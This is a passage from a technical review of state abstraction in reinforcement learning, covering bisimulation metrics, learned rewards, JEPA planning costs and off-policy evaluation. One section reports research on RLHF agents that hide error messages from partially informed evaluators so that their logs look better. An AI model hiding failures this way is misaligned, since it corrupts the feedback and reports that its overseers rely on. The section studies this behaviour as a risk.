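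Nobody can measure the largest loss over all camera images, so training minimises an average over the data. Gelada and colleagues prove weaker results for this case. For a policy with smooth enough values, the error in the predicted Q-values, averaged over the states and actions that policy visits, is at most the combined average loss divided by 1 − γ. For any two states, however, the bound on their difference in value includes this quantity times 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of time the policy spends in each. If γ is 0.9, the combined loss is 0.001 and the policy spends a thousandth of its time in each state, this term is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20. An encoder with a small training loss may therefore merge two rare states with very different values.

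The two losses also compete. If the encoder gives every state the same output, the next output is perfectly predictable and the transition loss is zero. The reward loss discourages this collapse, but only weakly when rewards are sparse. If a reward of 1 arrives once in 1,000 steps, a constant encoder that always predicts 0 has an average reward loss of only 0.001.

Gelada and colleagues saw training stall near such a point in a simple task where an agent runs round a track. Training recovered after a few thousand iterations, but they report that recovery is often much harder in complex environments such as Atari games. When they added the two losses to an existing Q-learning agent, performance improved fairly consistently across 60 Atari games. Predicting the next representation worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next image, both of which force the encoder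 to store irrelevant detail.

### Distances that depend on the policy

A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from meeting the model rule's condition for merging. For each action, it takes a weighted sum, with fixed weights, of the difference in reward between the two states and the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. The distance between the states is the largest of these sums over all actions, and it is zero exactly when the model rule would merge them. If the reward term has weight 1 − γ and the Wasserstein term has weight γ, the states' V\* values differ by at most the distance divided by 1 − γ.

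Finding the largest total is hard when there are many actions, so most encoders use an on-policy version, which averages over the actions of the current policy π:

d_π(s,t) = |r_π(s) − r_π(t)| + γ W(s,t).

Here r_π is the average reward under π, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, measured with d_π itself. The values of two states under π differ by at most the distance d_π between them. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), which trains an encoder so that distances between representations match d_π.

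The bound covers only the current policy. Suppose the delivery robot always charges. It earns 0 at either battery level and always ends up with a full battery, so d_π between full and low is zero, and the encoder may merge them. Delivering would earn 10 in one state and −20 in the other, but d_π doesn't include this difference because the policy never delivers. The version that takes the largest total over actions would put the two states 30 apart.

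*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) proves that d_π is at most the largest difference in average reward between two states under the policy, divided by 1 − γ. So until the agent finds a reward, every distance is zero, whatever the environment looks like. An encoder that fits these distances gives every state the same representation, which makes the reward harder to find. The paper also describes the opposite failure, in which a learned model predicts representations outside the range of real ones and the distances grow without limit.

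Their remedies are a cap on the size of the representation, a bonus for reaching states that the model predicts badly, and an additional loss from an inverse model. They tested these on a pole-balancing task, with the range of rewarded angles narrowed to 1 per cent of its usual width. DBC struggled, while plain Soft Actor-Critic solved the task. When they added random numbers to the observations, Soft Actor-Critic failed too, but DBC with the cap and the bonus still succeeded. They warn that an encoder that drops whatever seems unrelated to its task could lead to unsafe decisions in unfamiliar situations.

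*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that DBC assumes Gaussian transitions when it computes distances. More recent papers change the metric. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual reward difference is too imprecise to separate some states, and lets the weights adapt during training. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses differences in predicted reward instead, and proves that the average distance between states with zero reward then stays above zero. This rules out total collapse, but the encoder may still fail to separate the states that matter.

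### Self-prediction and control sufficiency

A self-predictive encoder learns to predict its own next output. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, show that many methods with different names share this condition. An encoder that always gives the same output also meets it, so self-prediction is not enough on its own. Self-prediction combined with predicting the expected reward amounts to the model rule.

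Ni and colleagues also prove that an agent that learns Q\* does not need a separate reward model. If the learned values equal Q\* and the representation z predicts the distribution of its successor z′, the reward is

R(z,a) = Q\*(z,a) − γ × the expected value of max over a′ of Q\*(z′,a′).

The representation therefore already determines the reward. This justifies adding only one loss to ordinary Q-learning, for predicting the next representation. But the theorem does not cover early training, when the learned values are far from Q\*.

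Whether such an encoder collapses can depend on the training procedure as well as the loss. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the representation cannot collapse if both the predictor is always optimal for the current encoder and the updates treat the target, which is the encoder's output for the next state, as fixed. In tests on random MDPs, removing either condition led to collapse.

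*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states that a representation can be sufficient for prediction without being sufficient for control. Consistent with this, *VJEPA* (2026) proves that a predictive representation supports optimal control, but only if it also determines the cost of each outcome. Without that condition, a representation can predict its own future perfectly after losing the variable on which the cost depends. The forward objective of Rakelly and colleagues avoids this by also rewarding variety in the next representation, so dropping a predictable variable lowers the score.

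Control sufficiency is a weaker requirement than full prediction. In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) study tasks with a hidden context that stays fixed for an episode, such as the load on a robot. They call a summary of the agent's experience weakly control-sufficient if some policy based on it and the current state earns as much reward as the best policy that sees the context. Such a summary can merge two loads if the same actions are best for both.

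The optimal Q-values for such a summary match the true ones only on average. If an action is worth 8 with one load and 4 with the other, and the two loads are equally likely, its value given the summary is 6. The proof assumes that the state and summary together are Markov. Without this assumption, the definition ensures only that a good policy exists. As with the action rule, the agent may not learn it.

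Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure how much loss a representation causes even with the best possible controller. Their controller decides whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. It receives the governing policy text and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the model's internal activity using a few active features at a time. They split the controller's excess loss into losses from missing information, limits on the rules it may use, and imperfect training.

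Human raters scored the responses of a small model, SmolLM2, and Li and Shen converted the scores to losses between 0 and 1. On 96 situations from policy areas not used for fitting, missing information alone added 0.117 to the average loss with one autoencoder and 0.108 with another. On an earlier sample of 80 situations, it added about 0.035 with each. Training the controller better could not remove this added loss. The figures are exact for the recorded responses and scores, but the loss on future responses could differ.

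Li and Shen also show that comparing states two at a time can miss a conflict, meaning a group of states with no best action in common. Suppose the best actions are clarifying or helping in one state, clarifying or refusing in another, and helping or refusing in a third. Each pair of states shares a best action, but no action is best in all three. An encoder that learns from pairs which states share a best action could therefore put all three in one block. The Q\* rule avoids this problem because if s matches t and t matches u, then s also matches u. Li and Shen prove that with m possible actions, every conflict contains a conflicting group of at most m states, so checking groups up to that size is enough.

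### What the guarantees assume about data

All the guarantees above apply to an ideal encoder. Rakelly and colleagues assume perfect optimisation and data that cover every state. They point out that an objective that fails under these conditions will also fail under realistic ones, but one that succeeds may still fail in practice.

| Training objective | Guarantee at a perfect optimum | Coverage it assumes |
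|---|---|---|
| Forward information | Q\* rule, if rewards depend only on the state | Every state and action has a nonzero probability |
| Inverse model plus contrastive term | Markov property, for policies that act alike in each block | Every such policy, at every step |
| Largest reward and transition losses | Ground-optimal policy, if the model is smooth enough | Every state and action |
| Average reward and transition losses | Accurate values on average for one policy | The states and actions that policy visits |
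| On-policy bisimulation distance | Equal values for merged states under the current policy | Accurate rewards and transitions under that policy |
| Q\* plus next-representation prediction | Model rule | Every history and action |

Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, point out that methods based on inverse models provably ignore uncontrollable features only if the policies that gathered the data ignored them too. If a human operator steers differently when the sky is red, the sky's colour helps predict the action, so training encourages the encoder to keep it. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) adds that multi-step inverse models must look a fixed number of steps ahead, so they may miss information relevant to control.

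Bastankhah and colleagues propose that the agent gather its own data by maximising empowerment, a measure of how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. This requires no reward or existing dataset. One of the resulting representations merges states that offer the same outcomes, even if the actions have different names. For example, it merges matching states from two versions of a game that differ only in having the jump and crouch buttons swapped. An agent using this representation therefore needs the same translation step as one using a homomorphism.

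## How the representation changes the reward that is learned

Many agents get no reward from their environment and instead infer one from ratings, demonstrations or a picture of the goal. Because they usually do this using a representation instead of the ground state, the representation affects what they aim for as well as how well they can act.

A reward defined on abstract states gives every ground state in a block the same value. If the true rewards differ within a block, a regression can at best learn their average over the training data. An engineer can find those differences by inspecting the block when the true rewards are known, but not when the reward is learned, because nobody has written down the true values.

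Suppose customers rate a delivery robot's trips, and the true reward is x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ is the robot's speed and x₂ is how hard it shakes the parcel. In the training data, the robot always drives on the same rough pavement, so x₂ is about 0.5x₁. If the representation keeps only speed, a regression gives speed a weight of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ deviates from 0.5x₁ with a standard deviation of 0.05, the regression explains 92 per cent of the variance in the ratings. It would fit held-out trips on the same pavement equally well.

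Now let the robot choose its route:

| Trip | Speed x₁ | Shaking x₂ | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual pavement | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Smooth path, fast | 4 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Cobbles | 2 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The learned reward is right for the first two trips, which resemble the training data. But it gives the trip over cobbles the same score as the trip over the usual pavement because both have the same speed. It also ranks the best trip last, and a robot trained on it would stand still.

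The learned weight also depends on where the data come from. If shaking rises by b for each unit of speed, the weight is 1 − 3b, which is positive for b below 1/3 and negative above it. Putting shaking back into the representation is necessary but may not be enough, because the data must also include trips in which speed and shaking vary separately. If shaking (x₂) is exactly 0.5 times speed (x₁) in every recorded trip, weights of 1 on speed and −3 on shaking fit no better than weights of −0.5 and 0.

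### Human input that the features cannot explain

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for signs that a feature is missing. Their robot arm assumes that a person wants to minimise a cost θ·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lists the features of a movement x and θ gives their weights. It also assumes that people choose imperfectly, so that a movement's probability is proportional to

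e^(−β θ·Φ(x)).

β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the cost, and β = 0 means the person acts at random. Earlier methods usually fix β, so the robot has to attribute every input to some combination of the features it represents. Bobu and colleagues estimate β along with θ. If the best-fitting β is near zero for every θ, the person probably cares about something the robot does not represent.

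Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the estimates spread across all weights at the lowest values of β, as intended.

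The method failed when the person was in a different position. Some of the movements that avoided the body then also avoided the laptop, and from one of these the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. As with speed and shaking, a known feature stands in for a missing one as long as the two vary together. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and pooling all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence again. Detecting a missing feature therefore depends on varied demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues add that a richer set of features makes detection harder, because some combination will explain almost any single demonstration.

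People can also push the arm while it moves. For these corrections, the robot estimates β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on the person's effort. A straight push towards the table lowers the cup efficiently, so β is high. Turning the cup upright may also lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so β is low and the robot mostly ignores the change in height.

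In a second study, 12 participants corrected the arm on four tasks, under both this method and one with a fixed β. The two methods performed equally well when the robot knew the relevant feature. When it did not, estimating β brought the arm's movements significantly closer to the intended ones, and participants reported less unintended learning. However, estimating β does not supply the missing feature, and participants did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task.

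Two recent papers have the robot ask for help. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) builds on the observation that features people care about vary little across their demonstrations, while features the demonstrations leave open vary widely. The robot names the open features in plain language and requests demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the reward better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose which pairs of behaviours a person should compare. This detection would help with speed and shaking if the robot measured both, but it assumes that a set of candidate features is available, so the robot cannot ask about a feature outside that set.

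### Evaluators who see only part of the state

Human evaluators can also lack information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, a model learns a reward that predicts their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what happened, such as a log file, while the agent sees the full state.

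If an evaluator sees o, the learned return for a sequence of states s is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′).

G is the true return, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator assigns to each sequence s′ that could have produced o. This is a block average weighted by the evaluator's belief. Unlike in ordinary merging, the agent can tell the members of a block apart and choose the one that suits it.

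In one of their examples, an agent tries to install a software package and can hide any error messages. An empty log means either that the agent skipped the package or that it hid a failure. A success is worth 10, a failure −5 and skipping 0. Hiding errors subtracts 1 whether or not the installation succeeds, and half of all attempts fail. Installing is therefore worth 2.5 on average if errors are left visible and 1.5 if they are hidden. An evaluator who finds both explanations of an empty log equally likely values the log at −3, the average of 0 for skipping and −6 for a hidden failure. A visible failure gets −5, so the agent learns to hide errors. It stops only if the evaluator thinks the probability that an empty log is a hidden failure is above 5/6.

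Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy must show either deceptive inflation or overjustification when it maximizes apparent return but not true return and the ground-optimal policy does the reverse. Deceptive inflation means that the average overestimate is larger than the ground-optimal policy's. Overjustification means that the average underestimate is smaller, at the expense of true return. One of these must occur because, for any policy, apparent return minus true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, and this difference is larger for the learned policy. An agent overjustifies, for example, if it proves that it did the work by filling the log with details the user doesn't want.

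The discrepancy would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because its belief would then match what the agent does. In practice, the belief stays fixed while training changes the policy, so the weights are out of date.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a designer could correct for the evaluator's belief, using a simulated evaluator whose belief they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four test cases. The corrected version found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining case because the feedback lacked the necessary information. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. In the example above, the two kinds of success are worth 10 and 9, and feedback from an evaluator who finds them equally likely reveals only the average,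 9.5. Values of 0 for open success and 19 for success with errors hidden would give the same average but make hiding optimal.

Later work tries to change what the evaluator knows or to model that knowledge better. *RLHS* (2025) collects feedback on outcomes after simulating them, since people judge past events with less uncertainty than future ones. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modeling which features evaluators believe are present, for example by prompting a language model to take the evaluator's place. It suggests first testing the idea on synthetic evaluators in small MDPs.

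### Tasks that no reward on the given states can express

Perfect feedback would not help if the task depended on something the states leave out. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies and look for a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal.

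One task without such a reward is "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose state is the position (x, y). The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no such reward exists. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both best actions in every state, so a policy that zigzags between them is also optimal, even though it breaks the task's rule.

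The task becomes easy to express as a reward once the state includes the agent's last move. A reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 for turning makes every straight path optimal and every zigzag worse. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that a richer state can resolve a counterexample from Abel and colleagues. If an abstraction drops the last move, no reward can express the task.

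Abel and colleagues also show how to check whether any reward function can express a task. For each acceptable policy, their algorithm computes the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The policy's return is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the state's unknown reward. All acceptable policies must have equal returns, and these must be higher than the return of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. Because these requirements are linear in the rewards, a linear program can find suitable rewards or show that none exist, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The check assumes a finite Markov environment, so its answer may not hold for merged states that have lost the Markov property.

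They applied it to random tasks in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and such tasks became more common as the acceptable policies became less similar. Part of the limitation is that the reward is a single number per step. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that rewards with several components can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

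### Carrying a goal to a new set of states

A designer who replaces an agent's state space has to decide what the old goal means in the new one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposes deriving this from the two models' predictions. The old and new models share actions and sensor readings but have different hidden states. De Blanc looks for two maps, one in each direction, that send each state to a probability distribution over the other model's states.

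Good maps between the old and new models make the models' predictions agree. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the new model. The same should hold in reverse and for sensor readings. The method adds up the mismatches, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another), and searches for the maps with the smallest total. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

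The test case is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells until it learns there are five. The agent can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is the right end. In the best of ten searches, each end of the new corridor mapped to the same end of the old one, and the new middle cell was split almost evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as most people would expect.

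The answer is less obvious for other goals. If the agent had wanted the third of the four cells, the same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell 0.496. The method doesn't show that the designer would agree, because it is based only on predictions and not on why the old goal mattered. It also arbitrarily weights all states equally, however rarely the agent visits them, and weights errors about transitions the same as errors about sensor readings. The search ended in several different local optima. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a starting point. The constraint on blocks also applies here, so two new states that map to the same old states must have the same utility, even if the new model reveals a difference that people would care about.

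### When distance to the goal becomes the objective

Some recent planners receive an image of the goal instead of a written reward, and try to minimise the distance to it in the encoder's output space. A leading example is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts future representations instead of future images. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder and a predictor together on recordings without rewards. One loss penalises errors in predicting the next representation, and another prevents collapse by spreading the representations towards a Gaussian distribution.

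To plan, the agent samples sequences of actions, predicts the final representation ẑ for each, and refines the sequences with the lowest cost

‖ẑ − z_goal‖².

The encoder therefore determines what counts as success. If it gives two situations the same vector, reaching either one counts as reaching the goal. Even if it gives every situation a different vector, the distances between vectors determine which plans seem to make progress. Neither training loss ties those distances to the number of steps remaining.

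You, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, measured the result in Two-Room, where a dot moves between two rooms through a doorway. For one goal, they compared each position's cost with the length of its shortest path to the goal. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 means identical orderings, was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. Some distant regions had a lower cost than their surroundings, and in every failed episode the agent became trapped far from the goal. The success rate was 91 per cent for goals 25 steps away and 27 per cent for goals 75 steps away.

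Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same pattern in a reproduction of the model and in the original authors' released weights. In the reproduction, the average distance between representations rose with true distance up to about 120 units and then fell, so moving away from the goal could lower the cost. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent ended farther from the goal than it began. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports similar flattening in two other planners, SD-JEPA and DINO-WM. But DINO-WM had no failures on nearby goals in Two-Room, so a cost that is flat far from the goal does not necessarily cause failures on short trips.

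The encoder had not lost the dot's position. Singh recovered it from the frozen representation almost perfectly with a linear model. An encoder can therefore keep everything that control needs and still supply a bad objective. Changing only the cost, with no retraining of the encoder or predictor, had a large effect on 50 goals that were 100 steps away:

| Cost | Correlation with true distance | Cost across the wall, relative to the same distance within a room | Goals reached |
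|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between representations | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned estimate of the steps between two images | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The learned estimate tracked straight-line distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but the agent reached more goals with it because it added a penalty for crossing the wall. With the released weights, however, the agent reached 34 per cent of the goals using the learned estimate, compared with 70 per cent using decoded positions and 14 per cent using the original cost. The released model's predictions had drifted away from real representations, and the learned estimate was unreliable on those predictions. Singh tested one environment with one training run per model, so the exact ranking of the costs may not hold in other environments or training runs.

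You et al. instead measure distance along the data. They link each training representation to its close neighbours and use the length of the shortest path through the resulting graph as the cost. Success on the farthest Two-Room goals rose from 27 to 95 per cent, and success on two object-moving tasks rose by about 15 points. The new cost also did better when a simulator replaced the learned predictor, so the gains did not come only from compensating for prediction errors.

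The number of steps between two recorded images is another source of information about progress. In a block-pushing task, *Progress-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) found that this number had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the distance between the images' representations and 0.95 with a cost learned from the recordings. Yet in tasks that depend on contact with objects, using the step counts to train the encoder and then planning with ordinary distance gave better control. Step counts also reflect the habits of whoever made the recordings. If an operator always took a detour between two nearby places, the learned cost may treat them as far apart.

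Other repairs reshape the encoder so that plain distance works better. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) trains it so that distance approximates the cost of reaching the goal. Success in random mazes rose from 54 to 63 per cent with a distance that can differ by direction, but fell to 43 per cent when the encoder was also trained on prediction. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (Fu and Ning, 2026) makes actions that point in similar directions move the representation in similar directions, and gained up to 20 points over LeWorldModel. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) calibrates distances to selected differences in the task's state. Someone has to choose those differences, which brings back the risk of omitting a feature.

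A stronger search can lead to worse results because it finds plans whose predicted outcomes are too good. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used gradient steps to improve plans in a maze, then executed them from the same starting states. After 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps, the executed distance to the target was 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4, while the gap between predicted and executed distance grew from 8.6 to 16.7. Both distances are measured in the encoder's space, so any mismatch between that space and real progress would be an additional error. Among plans from the full search, the model picked the best of eight no more often than chance. It was better at ranking plans from a network trained on recorded behaviour, and choosing among 100 of those reduced the executed distance to 20.2 without any gradient steps.

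## Evaluating a policy through the same abstraction

Before using a policy learned from logged data, a team can estimate how well it will perform with off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under another policy. This matters most where a live trial would be slow or dangerous, as in medicine. But if the evaluation merges states in the same way the learning did, it can repeat the mistake the team hopes to catch.

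### Three ways to use old data

Let π be the policy to evaluate and b the behaviour policy that produced the data.

One way to evaluate a policy π is to estimate an MDP by counting, as described earlier, and calculate π's expected return in it. The abstraction φ determines which states are merged, and so which records go into each average.

Importance sampling needs no model. It gives a recorded trajectory more weight if π would have produced it more often than b did. For n trajectories, the estimate is

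V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ ρᵢₜ rᵢₜ,

where rᵢₜ is the reward at step t of trajectory i. The weight ρᵢₜ is the product of the ratios π(a | s) / b(a | s) over all steps up to t. When people made the recorded decisions, nobody knows b exactly, so the team has to estimate it. φ enters here if the team estimates b(a | φ(s)), the share of each action within a block.

Fitted Q-evaluation learns Q^π by repeated regression. Each round fits Q(s,a) to the recorded reward plus γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′,a′), using the Q from the previous round. The estimate of π's value is the average of the final Q over starting states and the actions π takes there. With an abstraction, the regression takes only φ(s) as its state input, so for each action it gives every state in a block the same value.

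### A block that reverses the verdict

Suppose a block holds 100 patients with a mild form of a disease and 100 with a severe form. Doctors can see the difference, so they treat 20 of the mild cases and 80 of the severe ones. Treatment raises survival from 90 to 95 per cent in mild cases and from 40 to 60 per cent in severe cases.

| Patients | Survivors among the treated | Survivors among the untreated |
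|---|---|---|
| Mild | 19 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Severe | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Whole block | 67 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

A model of the block therefore predicts 67 per cent survival if doctors treat everyone and 80 per cent if they treat no one. The true figures are (95 + 60) / 2 = 77.5 per cent and (90 + 40) / 2 = 65 per cent. This reversal, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox, occurs because severe cases make up 80 per cent of the treated patients but only 20 per cent of the untreated ones.

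Importance sampling gives the same wrong answer if it uses block-level probabilities. Doctors treated half the block, so the probability b of either choice is 0.5. To evaluate treating everyone, importance sampling gives each treated patient a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and each untreated patient a weight of 0. The estimate is 2 × 67 / 200 = 67 per cent. For treating no one, it is 2 × 80 / 200 = 80 per cent. Fitted Q-evaluation also returns 67 and 80 per cent, because with a single decision it averages the outcomes for each action.

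Agreement between the three methods is therefore not evidence that any of them is right. More data does not help, because all three estimates converge to the wrong values. A team that learned "treat no one" from these blocks would get a forecast of 80 per cent, confirm it with an evaluation that seemed independent, and then see 65 per cent in practice. In the four-state task with solid and dashed actions, by contrast, the forecast could match the outcome even though the policy was wrong.

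### Merging the outcomes but not the probabilities

The error disappears if the weights depend on severity. A mild patient had a 0.2 chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5. Each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The estimate for treating everyone is then (5 × 19 + 1.25 × 48) / 200 = 77.5 per cent, and the same method gives 65 per cent for treating no one.

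Doubly robust methods combine reweighting with fitted Q-values and converge to the right answer if either part is correct. With block-level inputs both parts are wrong, and the combined estimate is still 67 per cent. If the weights use severity, the correction adds 10.5 points to the block's Q-value of 67, which gives 77.5.

Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) prove in *Abstract Reward Processes* that this kind of repair works for any φ, however crude. They first consider data gathered under the policy to be evaluated. If the model's averages weight each ground state by how often that policy visits it, the model predicts the policy's return exactly. If φ puts every state in a single block, the model multiplies the expected length of an episode by the average reward per step, which gives the expected total reward.

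The theorem covers episodes without discounting, but the delivery robot example shows that the idea also works with discounting. A robot that always delivers alternates between a full and a low battery. If each step counts γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before, the full battery gets 52.6 per cent of the weight. The average reward is then 0.526 × 10 − 0.474 × 20 = −4.21, and −4.21 / (1 − 0.9) = −42.1, which is the policy's true return. The earlier forecast of 70 was wrong because it weighted the two battery levels incorrectly.

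When the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, Chaudhari and colleagues multiply each record's count by its importance weight before building the model. The ratios in that weight use the action probabilities in the ground states, not in the blocks. With this correction, the estimate converges to the true return for every φ. However, each evaluated policy needs its own model, and the ground-level probabilities must be known or estimated. If severity wasn't recorded, the weights can't be computed from these data.

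The weights also vary more over long episodes. If b picks π's action half the time, after ten steps only about one trajectory in 1,024 has a nonzero weight, and its weight is 1,024. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore keep only the last few ratios in each product. This adds no lasting error if that many recent blocks are enough to predict the next one. Otherwise, it adds some bias but still reduces noise.

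The tests covered a pole-balancing task, a small video game and a sepsis simulator, and used k-means with randomly chosen starting centres to form the blocks. The best setting had a lower error than the existing methods in all twelve combinations of task and data size, and the median setting did in seven. The best settings used few blocks, 16 for the simulator's 747 states and 8 for the game's 400. But finding the best setting required knowing the true return, and the best choice changed with the amount of data, so the median is a better guide to what a team could expect.

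Keeping the evaluation separate from φ also lets us fairly compare policies that use different abstractions. Mandel, Liu and colleagues developed an unbiased method of this kind in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, for a game that chooses which concept a student sees next. The method led them to a new way of compressing the features. They then tried the best policies on 2,000 students, and the adaptive policy improved their measure of achievement by 32 per cent, significantly more than random and expert-designed baselines.

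### Why evaluation and control need different information

In the medical example, treatment is the best action for both kinds of patient, so the block satisfies the action rule, and "treat everyone" is both expressible and ground-optimal. The evaluation still puts that policy 13 points behind treating no one, when it is really 12.5 points ahead.

Even the stricter Q\* rule guarantees correct values only for the optimal policy. It allowed merging s, where every action earns 0.9 at once, with t, where the agent earns 1 a step later if it then picks the right action. A policy that picks a wrong action at that later step is worth 0.9 from s and 0 from t, but a model that weights the two states equally gives 0.45 for both.

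An abstraction can also be useless for finding the best policy yet adequate for evaluating a particular one. In the coin-toss problem, where choosing the matching colour earns 1, dropping the colour from the state halves the best achievable reward. But if the behaviour policy ignored the colour, the merged data still give the correct value for "always choose red", 0.5 per step.

The policy under evaluation may also use a variable that φ has dropped. Treating only severe cases would save (90 + 60) / 2 = 75 per cent of patients. Within the block, this policy looks the same as treating half the patients at random, so the block's averages give it an estimated value of (67 + 80) / 2 = 73.5 per cent.

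Importance sampling has a further requirement about the behaviour policy's inputs. Suppose treatment earns a reward of 1 on each of two days, regardless of who gives it. Doctor A treats with probability 0.9 each day, and doctor B with probability 0.1. Each doctor has half the patients and keeps them for both days. Dropping the doctor's identity satisfies the model rule, and a model of the merged data correctly values treatment on both days at 2.

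Importance sampling with the block-level probability of 0.5 gives 2.64 instead of the correct value of 2. Half the patients are treated on the first day, and with a weight of 2 they contribute 1. Forty-one per cent are treated on both days, and with a weight of 4 they contribute 1.64. The error arises because treatment on the first day is a clue to who the doctor is, and so to whether the patient will be treated again. Of the patients treated on the first day, 82 per cent are also treated on the second. Using 0.82 as the second day's probability lowers that day's weight from 4 to 2.44, which brings the total to 2.

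### How merging can make an evaluation more accurate

Abstraction can also help evaluation. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (Pavse and Hanna, 2022) studies a form of importance sampling that avoids long products of ratios. This method weights each recorded step by how often π reaches that state and action, divided by how often they appear together in the data. These ratios can also be extreme.

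Suppose two corridors both earn a reward of 1. The policy that collected the data takes the left one 99 per cent of the time, while π takes the right one 99 per cent of the time. Left trips therefore get a weight of about 0.01 and right trips a weight of 99. In 100 recorded trips, there is a 37 per cent chance that none went right, which makes the estimate about 0.01 instead of 1. If two went right, the estimate is about 2. Merging the corridors gives every trip a weight of 1, so the estimate is always 1.

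Pavse and Hanna prove that merging states never increases the variance of the true ratios. A block's ratio is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their frequency in the data, and averaging cannot spread values out. Their estimator requires each action to give the same reward in every state of a block. The corridors meet this condition, but the mild and severe patients do not, because their survival rates under treatment differ.

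Estimating the ratios from data is harder because the recorded transitions between blocks reflect the mix of ground states under b, while evaluating π requires the mix under π. The proof rules out this mismatch by assuming that merged states have the same transition probabilities between blocks and that π chooses actions with the same probabilities in all of them.

Four simulated robot tasks met only the condition on rewards. In one, an ant-like robot earns a reward for reaching a point in a maze, so the abstraction kept the robot's two coordinates and dropped the other 27 variables, such as limb angles. Different policies rarely put the limbs in the same position, but any policy that reaches the goal has to follow roughly the same route. For a given amount of data, the merged version had a lower error than the original method and was less sensitive to its training settings. Pavse and Hanna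 had two advantages that a team would not have in practice. They chose each abstraction by hand from a known reward function, and for the main comparison they picked each method's settings by their true error.

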